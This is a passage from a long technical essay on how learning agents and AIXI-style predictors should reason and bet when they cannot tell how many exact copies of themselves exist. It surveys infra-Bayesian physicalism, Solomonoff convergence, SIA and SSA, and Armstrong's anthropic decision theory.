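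This resembles Slepnev's copying game, where most starters had successors whose records favored SSA and most copies had records that favored SIA. If Kosoy is right, a learning agent doesn't have to decide how to count copies before it starts. But the claim doesn't help someone decide which average to care about. In the example with three actions, a robot that splits its weight gains nothing from taking a instead of b, because the two copies made in s0 share the weight one robot had before.

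### What has been proved

Kosoy presents the proposal as an argument, not a finished theorem. Kosoy assumes that robots can learn hypotheses of this kind, and infers that the average reward in a late population will then be close to the best that the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy thinks this guarantee should equal the highest average reward any policy could achieve, but says this still needs checking. Kosoy also conjectures that Bayesian agents most probably can't learn such environments.

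The general theory has firmer support. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that one can use Nirvana to turn many problems in which the environment depends on the agent's policy into sets of ordinary environments. It also proves that an agent that updates by the infra-Bayesian rule will not want to abandon its original plan later. A further result is that if some policy can learn a collection of hypotheses, an agent that plans optimally for a prior over them will learn the collection too. To apply this result to the robots, someone would still have to prove that some policy can learn the hypotheses in their case.

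The work also treats Nirvana as infinitely rewarding, whereas Kosoy's robots receive only 1 per step there. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes the smaller reward as mathematically cleaner but not always large enough to make Murphy guess correctly. Murphy may lose little by guessing wrong if the error would be revealed only in a very unlikely situation or in the distant future. The routines cacaca and cbcbcb avoid this problem because they differ at the second action.

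*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that, in two simpler settings, an agent can learn hypotheses that are sets of distributions. The settings are a series of separate choices and a series of short episodes in an environment with a limited number of states. The agent's shortfall is the gap between its reward and the best worst-case reward it could have secured if it had known the right set. In both settings, the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. The method isn't computationally efficient, and neither setting includes copying.

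*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies efficiency in repeated choices without states. It notes that some earlier work made learning efficient by assuming that the learner already knows the set of distributions, but in the paper's own setting the agent has to learn that set. The robots would also have to learn their set, since they don't start out knowing which actions copy them.

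Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In their experiments, it had a lower worst-case shortfall than standard learning agents when it faced uncertainty that it couldn't express as probabilities, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. This supports part of Kosoy's proposal, because the robots' problem resembles Newcomb's. But the agent works only on problems without states, so it can't yet handle even the two-state example.

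In the interview with Filan, Kosoy describes a different theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in which the number of copies with the same history doesn't matter. An agent that follows this theory considers whether the universe runs its program with a given history as input, not how many times. Kosoy argues that the number isn't well defined. Two servers in separate rooms might seem to run two copies, but it is less clear how many copies run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires.

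The theory still distinguishes copies that have seen different things, so all five robots at step 4 of the two-state example would count separately. But when action a turns one robot in s0 into two, both have the same memories until they next take c. Until then, according to physicalism, there is no fact about whether the universe contains one of them or two.

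## What convergence theorems guarantee when the number of copies is unknown

Several well-known theorems guarantee that an ideal learner will converge on the truth about what it will observe. The program in the hall never changes its odds on a thousand copies, which is consistent with these theorems because the program can forecast its temperatures without knowing how many other machines receive them.

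### Solomonoff's bound

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict a series of symbols without knowing what process produces it. The predictor takes a weighted average of the forecasts of every process a computer could simulate. Like AIXI, it halves a process's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that simulates the process. That program's length is the process's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K.

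Suppose a 100-bit program prints a feed of zeros and ones exactly, and the predictor always guesses the symbol it considers more probable. When it guesses wrong, it has given the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it gives the whole feed so far falls by at least half. That probability can't fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the weight of the 100-bit program, because that program predicts every symbol correctly. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the feed runs.

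Most feeds are partly random, so nobody could guess every symbol. For these feeds, Solomonoff's theorem limits how far the predictor's probabilities stray from the true ones. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that K limits the expected sum, over all time steps, of the squared difference between the two. For a feed of zeros and ones with a K of 100, that sum is at most about 35, so on average no more than about 3,500 forecasts can ever be off by ten percentage points or more. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* derives a similar limit on wrong guesses. If someone who knew the true process would make a million wrong guesses, the predictor should make at most about 24,000 more.

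Suppose that the 100-bit program simulates the hall with one machine, and a 110-bit program simulates it with a thousand. Both print the same feed. The shorter program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, and that ratio never changes. But even if a thousand machines are running, the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses, because the proof applies to any program that prints the right feed, even one that simulates the wrong number of machines.

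*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes a predictor that uses only the best explanation of the data so far, and shows that its expected total squared error is also finite. In the hall, such a predictor could forever use an explanation with the wrong number of machines without making worse forecasts.

Some versions of the theory don't distinguish the two explanations. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over streams. One machine and a thousand machines are then the same hypothesis, so the predictor can't be uncertain about which is true.

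### When forecasters come to agree

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two forecasters, here called Paula and Quentin, who watch the same stream. If Quentin gives a positive probability to every event that Paula considers possible, Paula should be certain that his forecasts will merge with hers. This means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the stream will shrink to zero.

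*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on this reading, the theorem is only about what Paula believes will happen. But if her probabilities are the true ones, Quentin's forecasts will converge to the truth with probability 1.

The events can concern the whole infinite future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of "all ravens are black". Suppose a camera shows one bird a day forever, and every raven it shows is black. If a learner gives some weight to the true process, its probability that all these ravens are black approaches 1, although at any time it has seen only a finite number of birds.

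*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that Solomonoff's predictor reaches "the correct belief for any hypothesis", but a hypothesis here means a set of possible streams, such as all those in which every raven is black. In the hall, no set of temperature series corresponds to there being a thousand machines, so the theorem doesn't cover the number of machines. It would if the feed included the power meter, because a thousand machines would then correspond to the set of streams in which nine readings in ten are "high" in the long run.

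The neutral and confident programs, which start at 50% and 99%, satisfy the theorem trivially because their temperature forecasts never differ. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* also proves a betting version, in which a sceptic bets against both forecasters at the odds they offer. She has a strategy that discredits at least one of them unless their forecasts converge. She can't use it to decide between these two programs, because they offer the same odds on every series of temperatures and any bets that discredited one would discredit the other.

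*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition on Quentin's probabilities is essentially necessary for this kind of merging. Suppose he is watching a coin and spreads his belief smoothly over every bias from 0 to 1. He then gives zero probability to heads making up exactly half of all tosses in the long run. If the coin is fair, this is certain to happen, but he will still give it zero probability however many tosses he sees. Even so, his forecast for the next toss will approach 1/2.

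*Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) describes a weaker kind of merging, introduced by Diaconis and Freedman, that can still occur in such cases. It concerns beliefs about the unknown quantity itself, here the coin's bias. Two Bayesians with different priors merge in this sense if and only if one of them would converge on the quantity's true value, whatever it was. The programs in the hall do not merge in this sense, because neither would converge on the true number of machines in both cases.

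### Two buttons and a hidden payment

How much an agent needs to know depends on what it is trying to achieve. In an example adapted from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, it rains one day in three, but a forecaster thinks it rains one day in four. If she only has to guess "wet" or "dry", she guesses "dry" every day, as she would if she knew the truth. But if someone offers her a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 when it rains, she turns down a good bet.

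A set of hypotheses is *learnable* if a single policy makes the agent's average regret (its shortfall per round from not knowing the truth) shrink to zero whichever hypothesis is true. For example, suppose one of two levers pays $1 every time, the other pays nothing, and the agent sees what it receives. It can try one lever and switch if it gets nothing, so it loses at most $1 in total. After a thousand rounds, its average regret is at most a tenth of a cent.

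The operator can offer a similar choice that no agent can learn to make correctly. She gives every machine two buttons. In each round, button A earns a charity $1 if only one copy exists, and button B earns it $1 if a thousand copies exist. All the copies press the same button, she makes at most one payment per round, and she never reveals whether she has paid. Whichever button they press, the feed is the same with one copy as with a thousand.

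Let a be the share of the first T rounds in which a given policy presses A. The policy can depend only on what the program has observed and done, which is the same on both hypotheses, so a is the same too. If one copy exists, the policy loses $1 in every round in which it presses B. If a thousand exist, it loses $1 in every round in which it presses A. So

average regret with one copy = 1 − a

average regret with a thousand copies = a

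These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. This holds for every policy and every number of rounds, so the two hypotheses are not learnable.

| Policy | Average regret with one copy | Average regret with a thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 0 | 1 |
| Always press B | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Press A in one round out of a hundred | 0.99 | 0.01 |

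A policy can change which regret is larger, but it can't lower both. If it presses A once, B twice, A four times, B eight times and so on, each average regret swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, one rising as the other falls.

Randomness wouldn't help either. If each copy chose its button independently at random, the operator could pay in proportion to the share of copies that pressed the right one, and the expected regrets would still add up to 1. Thompson sampling, for example, picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This works well in a wide range of environments where agents see their rewards. But in the two-button game, a program that starts out 99% sure that there are a thousand copies would press B 99% of the time forever, with the regrets shown in the last row of the table.

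The guarantee gets worse as the number of possible copy counts grows. Suppose any number of copies from 1 to 1,000 could exist and the operator provides a button for each number. The average regrets under the thousand hypotheses then add up to 999, so every policy has an average regret of at least 0.999 under one of them.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier game, in which pressing for a minute cost the charity $99 with one machine running and gained it $900 with a thousand. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret presses in 100 of every 111 minutes. Its average regret is about $89 a minute in either case, because it presses too often if one machine is running and not often enough if a thousand are.

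### When the agent sees everything it cares about

The proof requires that the program cannot see the payment. If the reward depends only on the program's own stream, as when the operator rewards good temperature forecasts, each policy has the same expected reward under both hypotheses. The best policy is then the same under both, so not knowing the number of copies does not reduce the program's expected reward.

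This holds for larger sets of hypotheses too. Suppose a program can learn to act well under every theory in some set of theories about the weather. If we combine each theory with every possible number of machines, and that number affects neither the feed nor the rewards, the same policy will work just as well for every combination. The enlarged set is therefore learnable, even though no program could learn the number of machines.

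Standard theories of reinforcement learning, including AIXI, make the reward part of what the agent observes, so this problem can't arise in them.

In her interview with Filan, Vanessa Kosoy calls this a defect of the standard framework. People care about the suffering of someone they can't see, and a machine built to make paperclips might care about paperclips it will never observe. An agent with such goals could face the two-button game.

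Occasional feedback is enough to solve the problem. If the operator publishes the charity's accounts at the end of each year, the program can press A for a year, read the accounts and then choose correctly from then on. It loses at most a year's payments, so after ten years its average regret is at most 1/10. But the accounts are part of what the program observes, so its stream of observations is no longer the same under both hypotheses.

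### A fear that one experiment would remove

A bad prior can also make an agent choose badly forever even when it sees its rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. To make AIXI do nothing, for example, they add a hypothesis that the world will behave exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect as long as it does nothing, but that any other action will send it to "hell", where its reward is zero forever.

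Suppose AIXI gives this hypothesis a weight of 99% and its usual mixture of hypotheses 1%, and a plan's value is its average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Any plan that involves doing something is worth at most 0.01, because it earns nothing if the hell hypothesis is true. If AIXI expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing nothing, it does nothing. While it does nothing, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the weights stay at 99% and 1%, just as the odds in the hall stay constant.

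This failure comes from too little exploration. If someone forced AIXI to act once and it then received a reward, the reward would disprove the hell hypothesis and AIXI would drop it immediately. Leike and Hutter note that researchers have proposed giving AIXI an extra drive to explore. Neither remedy would work in the two-button game, because the program would see the same temperatures after every possible series of presses.

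Exploration can also lead to a large, permanent loss. Leike and Hutter describe another environment, in which the agent's first action sends it either to hell or to "heaven", where its reward is 1 forever. If the agent doesn't know which action leads where, its average regrets on the two possibilities again add up to 1. Researchers call such an irreversible mistake a *trap*. An agent that falls into a trap may find out at once that it chose wrongly, but it can't go back. In the two-button game, by contrast, the program can choose again in every round but never finds out whether it has chosen correctly.

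Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Every policy in the two-button game is also Pareto optimal, because a gain on one hypothesis always brings an equal loss on the other. So a proof that a policy is Pareto optimal gives the program no reason to choose it.

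### Agents that predict their own actions

Theories of embedded agents might handle copies better than AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's method to a single record of the agent's alternating actions and observations. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

In one very simple test environment, each observation repeats the action the agent has just taken. A person would soon notice the pattern. But for some series of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next observation provably does not converge to 1. No program could print such a series, and the proof does not establish whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

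The problem arises partly because joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, since some of the programs it considers stop printing. After rescaling them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns, whatever actions it takes, to predict any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

The convergence theorems cover predictions of observations. Whether joint AIXI would act well is still an open question. The theorems also don't represent copies. They use a single agent's record, so they can't distinguish one machine from a thousand with the same record.

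*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses hypotheses called "universes", each of which gives probabilities for both the actions and the observations of one agent. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the agent's forecasts of both merge with the true probabilities if its prior gives some weight to the true universe.

The condition on the prior is hard to satisfy because the true universe includes the agent, and the agent's choices depend on its prior. Adding the agent's actual policy to the list of policies it considers possible would change its beliefs and might lead it to adopt a different policy, which might not be on the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs sets of hypotheses that avoid this circularity.

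The theory also covers action, though with a weaker guarantee than low regret. When several of these agents interact, they approach an arrangement in which each agent's policy is close to the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'. They approach an arrangement that is best given how similar they actually are only under further conditions.

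In this theory, copies can appear as other agents in the environment. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact duplicate. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its duplicate's choice can have a reason to cooperate.

An agent could also learn from such games that it has a copy. Suppose it plays twenty rounds and the other player matches its move every time. A copy in the same situation would certainly do this, while a player moving at random would have about a one in a million chance of doing it.

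But the hall might contain one such pair or five hundred. The theory derives one agent's universe by averaging over everything the other agents see and keeping only their effects on that agent's record. Pairs that never affect the agent don't change its universe, so one pair and five hundred pairs are again the same hypothesis. The agent's actions can't help it tell the two cases apart either, because the program makes the same moves in both.

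### Learning mathematics instead of the world

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed formal computational realism, uses hypotheses about the physical universe and the outputs of computer programs. An agent locates itself in a universe by checking whether that universe would differ if the agent's program gave a different output. In Kosoy's example, an agent must decide which hand to raise if it sees a red room. If the universe would differ depending on which hand the agent's program chose, then the universe runs that program with a red room as input.

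In this theory, the agent's goals can depend on which programs the universe runs and what they output, but not on the number of exact copies. It therefore can't prefer one button in the hall because there are a thousand copies of the agent, or the other because there is only one. The lower bound on regret doesn't apply to this agent, because the proof requires such preferences.

The problem returns in a similar game. Suppose the universe runs exactly one of two other programs out of the agent's sight, and the agent wants to press A if the first is running and B if the second is. If the agent's observations are the same either way, its average regrets in the two cases again add up to 1.

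This game uses two programs because Kosoy's original theory doesn't allow an agent to prefer that a program not run. As Kosoy explains to Filan, an agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, since a more detailed description of the universe might always show that it is. The agent also plans for the worst case, so such a preference would be pointless. Kosoy has since proposed a version without this restriction.

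The theory does deal with one problem that copies pose for learning. Someone might run the agent's program with false memories, and that copy could then learn from things that never happened. Kosoy's solution is for the agent to choose its policy as if it controlled only copies whose memories built up step by step. Sleep doesn't interrupt this, because the next observation still follows the last one. But the agent disregards a copy that starts with ready-made memories or remembers doing something the agent would never have done.

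Kosoy and Appel had not proved any limits on losses when they published the theory, but Kosoy describes what a simple one might look like. If the agent can learn which universe it is in by running an experiment without losing anything, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. This would help a program that could read the power meter without loss, but not one that received only temperatures.

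More recently, Kosoy has argued that agents can't in general learn hypotheses about the physical universe, because of traps. Mathematics is safer to learn. With enough computing power, an agent could learn what programs output by running them, as long as it could ignore any side effects. It could then use what it learned to work out a plan that is nearly optimal under its prior about the physical universe, but that prior would have to come from somewhere else.

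The program in the hall could use this method to work out which button has the higher expected payoff at even odds, or at 99 to 1. It could also simulate the hall after heads and after tails. But it would have to know how the operator's coin fell to tell which simulation matches the real hall.

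## Choosing a prior that no evidence will correct

An agent may have to bet on how many copies of it exist even if it will never learn the number. Suppose the operator tosses her fair coin, starts one copy on heads or a thousand on tails, and offers every copy a ticket that pays $1 if a thousand are running and nothing if only one is. Each copy has its own account for its gains and losses, and no copy ever sees the balance.

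A program that assigns equal probability to heads and tails and counts only its own ticket's payoff will pay up to 50 cents. A program that follows SIA will pay up to about 99.9 cents (1,000/1,001 of a dollar). No later observation will show either program that it paid too much, so a preference for one price needs some other justification. The same was true of the two-button game, where every policy had a high average regret on at least one hypothesis.

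### Counting copies that might exist

SIA gives a definite answer when the only possibilities are one copy and a thousand, but it can fail to give one when the program doesn't know how large the number could be. Suppose the operator has an unlimited supply of machines, and the program's prior for n copies is proportional to 1/n². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645, dividing each term by that total gives proper probabilities: 61% for one copy, 15% for two, and 99.94% for a thousand or fewer.

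If the prior probability of n copies is proportional to 1/n², SIA multiplies it by n, which leaves a weight proportional to 1/n. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so no rescaling can turn these weights into probabilities. The program could impose a maximum number of copies, but its answer would then depend on that maximum.

| Largest number of copies allowed | SIA's probability of a thousand or fewer |
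|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 100% |
| 1 million | 52% |
| 1 trillion | 27% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 3% |

SIA rescales its weights by dividing by the sum of n × P(n), which is the expected number of copies. As Armstrong notes, the rule fails when this expectation is infinite, which it can be even if the program is sure that the number is finite, as it is here. The odds between any two particular numbers still make sense. A thousand copies are a million times less likely than one before the weighting, and a thousand times less likely after it. But if the operator sold a ticket that paid a dollar for any number above a thousand, a follower of SIA who kept raising the maximum number of copies considered would eventually be willing to pay almost the full dollar.

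A prior that falls faster avoids the problem. If it is proportional to 1/n³, the weighted version is proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* relies on very small priors for theories with enormous numbers of copies, but a general preference for simple theories doesn't make the priors small enough. The number 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write, so a prior based on description length gives it a probability far greater than 1 in 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, and the expected number of copies is again infinite.

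The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, worries that anyone can multiply the number of hypothetical people by a trillion in a few words. Suppose a visitor tells the program that a hidden basement contains 10¹⁰⁰ more machines running it. The program gives this story a probability of one in 10²⁰, but SIA turns that into odds of about 10⁸⁰ to 1 in favor. If the program lowers its initial probability, the visitor can claim there are even more machines.

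Carlsmith replies that other respectable theories have the same trouble. A stranger who promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives in exchange for your wallet creates a similar problem for expected utility theory, and few people conclude that lives aren't worth saving. The blog post *Breaking The Fourth Wall* approvingly quotes Carlsmith's further point that infinite cases cause trouble for SSA too. Nobody can draw at random, with equal chances, from an infinite list of observers. Some defenders of SIA also accept the presumptuous philosopher's confidence to keep a simple rule that works well elsewhere.

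This shows that SIA isn't uniquely bad, but it doesn't determine a price for the program. Someone who worries about the stranger's offer can limit how much she values enormous payoffs. A follower of SIA could limit how many observers to count, but the table shows how much depends on that limit, and no observation could show that it was too low. If every theory under consideration implies infinitely many observers, SIA can't compare them, and *Is Many Likelier than Few?* concludes that SIA then has no predictive power.

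### The cost of an address

A preference for short descriptions can also affect the odds in another way. To predict what it will see, the program needs a description of the hall and an address that picks out one machine's feed. Choosing one machine from a thousand takes about ten bits, and each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so each address on tails gets about a thousandth of the weight of the only address on heads. The thousand addresses together weigh about as much as that one, and the price stays near 50 cents. But an address could instead give a position in the building, such as the third row and seventh shelf. It would then be the same length with one machine as with a thousand, and tails would get a thousand times the weight, as under SIA. If the extra machines needed a proportionally larger building, the addresses would get longer and the two effects would cancel. People who apply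 Solomonoff's method to copies therefore disagree about whether it favors larger numbers, and some suspect that it leaves something out. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, warns that combining such a prior with one physics-based way of locating oneself may lead to solipsism. The temperatures can't show which form of address is right, because every form predicts the same temperatures.

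### Odds that express goals

SIA and simplicity priors both assume that the program has a correct probability to find. In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher Emily Adlam argues that no correct probability exists for "pure" self-locating uncertainty, such as a program's doubt about which machine it is on when it knows the coin fell tails. Superficial self-locating uncertainty is different because it involves a process that someone can learn about. If a woman wakes without an alarm and wonders about the time, her body determined when she woke, and she can learn how it tends to behave. No such process put the program on machine 412 instead of machine 7.

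People can still bet on pure self-location, but Adlam argues that their odds express what they care about. In an example adapted from the philosopher David Albert, someone makes five copies of you, randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and keeps them asleep for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. When the copies wake, each must bet on its number before it can notice its own weight.

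The five copies think alike, so they all make the same bet. Even when they know all the facts, the best bet depends on how much they care about each copy's winnings. If they want the largest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they instead care about each copy in proportion to its mass, and the heaviest weighs more than the two lightest combined, they should bet on 10.

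In general, if the copies give weight cᵢ to the winnings of copy i, they should bet as if the probability of being that copy were

pᵢ = cᵢ ÷ (the sum of all the weights)

Once they have chosen the weights, they have nothing left to discover. By contrast, someone who wants to win as much money as possible betting on an ordinary coin still has to find out how often it lands heads. Repeating the experiment with the copies wouldn't help, because anyone who could follow one copy from trial to trial could identify it by its history, and the uncertainty would no longer be pure.

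Adlam finds only one constraint on the weights, which is that they can't be negative, because negative weights would lead the copies to accept bets that lose money for all of them. Adlam doubts that reason requires equal weights, as in the indifference principle of Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, though they may feel natural. One can divide the results of rolling a die into six faces, or into "one" and "not one", and the way the die is made and thrown shows which division deserves equal probabilities. One can also divide the copies by number or by mass, but there was no process like the throw of a die to show which of these divisions deserves equal probabilities.

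The philosopher Kelvin McQueen suggested a challenge to this view. If you know that none of the thousand observers you might be is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. If exactly one of them is a simulation, it seems you should be almost certain that you aren't it. Adlam replies that the certainty in the first case can rest on the ordinary fact that no simulation has experiences like yours. In the second case that fact is false, so it can't support near-certainty. The reply is consistent, but it allows you to be 99% confident that you are the one simulation in a thousand, which is hard to accept.

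The operator's ticket involves both kinds of uncertainty. The coin could have landed either way, and on tails the program also doesn't know which machine it is on. Adlam mostly sets such mixed cases aside, but recommends giving each possible world its ordinary probability first and then dividing that probability among the copies in that world. Tails therefore keeps its probability of 1/2, however the program divides that half among the thousand machines.

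On this approach, purely self-locating information should never change the probabilities of the worlds. Suppose the program learns from a label that it is on machine 1, which runs whether the coin lands heads or tails. The probability of tails stays at 1/2. Under SSA, it would drop from 1/2 to 1/1,001, and under SIA from 1,000/1,001 to 1/2.

This causes a problem if the program divides tails equally among the machines. Before it reads its label, it gives itself a 50.05% chance of being on machine 1, where its probability for tails would stay at 50%, and a 49.95% chance of being on another machine, where it would be certain of tails. On average, it expects its probability for tails to be about 75% after reading the label, although it now assigns 50%. Conitzer's example with two private coins shows a similar inconsistency in the same sort of rule. Adlam could answer that the division among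 machines only expresses how much the program cares about each copy and shouldn't be used to calculate an expectation. But then the program has no probability for reading "machine 1" on its own label.

If Adlam is right, the coin sets even odds for the ordinary part of the bet, and the factor of a thousand depends on the program's goals.

### What to pay when the copies choose together

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* sets the price without assigning any probability to being one copy or another. The program works out which instruction it would have given all its copies before the toss, using the coin's ordinary probability, its own goals, and the fact that all the copies will make the same choice.

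Suppose it cares about the total in all the accounts, and let x be the price in dollars. On tails, a thousand copies each gain 1 − x, and on heads one copy loses x. The expected change in the total is

½ × 1,000(1 − x) − ½ × x

which is positive when x is less than 1,000/1,001. If the program cares about the average balance instead, the thousand gains on tails count as one, and the expected change is

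½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x

so it pays up to 1/2. The two programs agree that the coin is fair and that a thousand copies would choose together. One bets like a follower of SIA and the other like a follower of SSA, but neither is mistaken about anything.

In the hall, no program was running before the toss that could have given instructions. Armstrong answers that the history of a decision shouldn't matter if the choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. If someone offered, for a fee, to restore your memories of the time before such an experiment, you would have no reason to pay, because the memories wouldn't help you choose.

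Selfish copies are harder to deal with, because "selfish" can mean different things. Suppose that on heads the operator picks the one machine to run at random. A program that cares only about its own physical machine loses money on heads only if that machine is picked, a one-in-a-thousand chance, so it pays up to 99.9 cents. A program that cares about whichever copy exists on heads, but only about itself on tails, pays up to 50 cents. For these cases Armstrong also needs the principle that agents facing the same linked choices and payoffs should decide alike. Someone who thinks an agent should ignore choices it doesn't cause could reject that principle.

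A program that cares about an average must also decide whom to include. If it includes ten other programs that run in the building whichever way the coin falls, the highest price it will pay rises from 50 cents to about 92, which corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1. SSA produced the same shift when its reference class included those ten programs. With a million outsiders, the program will pay almost the same price as one that cares about the total. Armstrong therefore compares SSA's trouble with reference classes to a familiar difficulty in ethics, that someone who wants to raise average welfare may choose differently if she counts more people.

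Caring about the average can also make the program seem to hold beliefs it doesn't have. Suppose the operator will give $1 to just one copy if a coin fell tails, and the program must choose between her original coin and a second, unrelated one. If the first coin fell tails, there are a thousand copies, so the dollar would raise their average by only a tenth of a cent. A prize that depends on the first coin is therefore worth 0.05 cents to the program, and one that depends on the second is worth about 25 cents. Someone who saw the program choose the second coin might conclude that it thought a thousand copies very unlikely. Armstrong uses a choice of this kind to explain the doomsday argument, which predicts early human extinction from the assumption that we are typical humans. An agent that cares about the average can seem to fear extinction without thinking it any more likely than the ordinary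 evidence suggests.

An agent shouldn't combine SIA's odds with its copies' combined gains, because it would then count the copies twice.

| Odds on a thousand copies | Whose gains the program counts | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | its own | 50 cents |
| 1 to 1 | all copies' | 99.9 cents |
| 1,000 to 1 | its own | 99.9 cents |
| 1,000 to 1 | all copies' | 99.9999 cents |

Only a program that counts the copies twice, once in its beliefs and once in its gains, would buy at 99.95 cents. On heads, the lone copy would lose 99.95 cents, and on tails a thousand copies would gain 50 cents between them. No one who cared about the total would have told the program before the toss to buy at that price. The second and third programs in the table pay the same price for different reasons, so we can't tell from their bets whether the factor of a thousand comes from their beliefs or from how they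 count gains.

An agent that cares about the total runs into the infinite sums again. Suppose the program's prior for n copies is still proportional to 1/n², and the ticket pays each copy $1 if there is more than one. An agent that cares about the average pays up to 39 cents, which matches the ordinary probability of more than one copy. For an agent that cares about the total, the expected gain is infinite at any price below $1. Armstrong notes that the theory still works if there is a limit to how much the agent can value any outcome. Unlike a limit on the number of copies, this limit wouldn't need evidence, because it would be part of the agent's goals.

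### If nobody mentions a coin

The fair coin has made things easier, because it gives the program a probability for tails that everyone accepts. Suppose instead that the program knows only that the operator started either one machine or a thousand, and has no idea how she chose. Let p be its prior probability for a thousand. Armstrong's method then gives

highest price, caring about the average = p

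highest price, caring about the total = 1,000p ÷ (1,000p + 1 − p)

The program still needs a value for p, and the temperatures will never correct it. A program that cares about the total and starts with p = 1/1,001 pays up to 50 cents for the ticket, and so does one that cares about the average and starts with p = 1/2. The operator can't tell these programs apart by selling them this ticket, although the first thinks a thousand copies are very unlikely.

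Anthropic decision theory therefore moves only part of the difficulty into the agent's goals. The program no longer has to ask whether its own existence is evidence for a thousand copies, but whether the operator started a thousand machines is still a question of fact. A program that gives the wrong answer a high prior will bet badly for as long as it runs. Adlam's approach has the same limitation because it also begins with a probability for each possible world.

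### Whether a thousand copies are a thousand of anything

A program that cares about experiences instead of account balances must also decide how much experience a thousand exact duplicates have. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one. Knowing that two lumps of matter are going through the same process doesn't obviously settle how many experiences there are. The answer matters morally, because if duplicates add no experience, copying a brain in severe pain doesn't increase the amount of pain.

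Bostrom argues that there are two experiences, and that there could even be a fraction of one when a computer runs a mind on unreliable parts or does only some of its calculations in parallel. Suppose the thousand machines have q times as much experience as one machine. With a fair coin, a program that cares about total experience should value the ticket at up to q/(q + 1) of a dollar. That is 99.9 cents if every machine adds a full experience, 71 cents if q is 2.5, and 50 cents if the duplicates add nothing. q would be 1 under Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, where running the same program twice with the same history makes no difference.

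The program also can't learn the value of q from its feed. SIA needs this value too, because counting observers requires deciding whether a thousand machines in the same state contain a thousand observers. Bostrom's answer is an argument about the mind, which no instrument in the hall could check.

Tomasik suggests thinking of yourself as all your copies at once. A program that does so isn't uncertain about which copy it is. It exists whether the coin falls heads or tails, so its existence isn't evidence about the toss, and it relies on its ordinary prior. It may still have a practical reason to act as if there are many copies, because its choice achieves more if there are. This larger effect is the factor of a thousand in the calculation for an agent that cares about the total.

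Müller (2025) goes much further in *Algorithmic idealism*, where an agent at any moment is a pattern of information called its *self state*. If the same pattern appears in a thousand machines, the agent is the pattern they all share, not one of the machines wondering which one it is. Müller holds that the question "how many agents are there?" has no well-defined answer, because the theory contains only self states and the chances of moving from one to another.

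These chances come from a universal method of induction. In Müller's preliminary version, a self state is a string of zeros and ones, the next state adds one digit, and Solomonoff's method gives the probability of each digit. Solomonoff proposed it for making forecasts, but Müller treats it as a law that determines what actually happens to the agent. The law depends only on the pattern, so the number of copies makes no difference.

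Müller applies this to people who might be living in a simulation. Suppose there is one unsimulated copy of you and a million exact simulations, and in each simulation a laughing face is about to replace the Moon. If you give every copy equal weight, you should expect to see the face, with odds of a million to one in its favor. On Müller's theory, you should expect the Moon to stay, because induction extends the regularities in your memory into the future.

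An engineer outside the simulations would still see a million simulated people stare at the face. Müller accepts this and says that what happens to an agent from its own point of view can differ from what an outsider sees happen to a copy of it. The simulated people would feel like you and remember your life, so the engineer couldn't test the theory by questioning them. Each of them would have evidence against the theory, but Müller would reply that agents seldom end up in such states.

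Müller and Adlam agree that the physical facts don't determine what someone should expect when there are many copies of her. Adlam concludes that reason doesn't require any particular expectation. Müller finds that absurd, since she will experience something, and adds a new law to determine what she should expect. In the preliminary version of his theory, an agent can never forget anything, because each state contains all the earlier ones. Müller is working on a replacement, and hopes that a successful version will predict some features of quantum theory.

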